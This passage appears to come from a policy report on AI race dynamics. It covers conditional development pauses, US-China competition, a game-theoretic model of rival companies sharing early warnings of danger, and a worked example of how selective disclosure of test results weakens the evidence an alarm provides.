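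However, a rival could wait for the pause to end. A definition that suits one company's internal organisation may also be hard for outsiders to check. And the company that paused would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether the others were following. For this last reason, Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to begin one.

China makes the same problem harder. Amodei argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese companies, which would otherwise pull ahead. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would probably take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show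 China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

Whether such a pause would persuade China depends on what Chinese leaders thought the United States was giving up. They might see the pause as a costly signal of restraint, or suspect that secret government projects were continuing. CSET warns that commercial actors and governments may judge the cost of a signal differently, and that several signals sent at once can contradict each other. A pause by American companies would be less convincing if American officials were promising to win the race.

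### Warnings that rivals distrust

A developer is more likely to stop if it believes that continuing is dangerous. A rival could share any evidence of danger it has found, but it would also benefit if others slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this problem using two AI companies, each with a private system that warns of danger. Each company decides whether to begin an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

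The model has two main results. First, companies set too high a threshold of risk for acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Second, a company that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can damage trust in all the evidence that the companies share.

Selective reporting makes an alarm much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A test always raises an alarm if the model is dangerous, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if it is not. If a company runs the test once and reports an alarm, its rival should raise its estimate to 53%. If the company runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports only that one of them raised an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate only to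 about 15%, because a safe model would have a 65% chance of causing at least one false alarm. A rival that does not know how many tests the company ran may discount an honest warning just as heavily.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves. The Hugging Face breach came close to meeting this condition. It affected other companies, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it, so rivals did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. Amodei said that two things had convinced him that AI development had to slow down: the breach and the growing speed of AI progress. The breach therefore only partly explains his change of mind, but he urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them.

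Governments have begun to create channels for such warnings. Amodei welcomed American steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. CSET cites the direct line between Washington and Moscow, set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as an earlier success. A hotline would deliver warnings faster, but the government receiving one would probably want enough detail to repeat the test on its own country's models before believing it.
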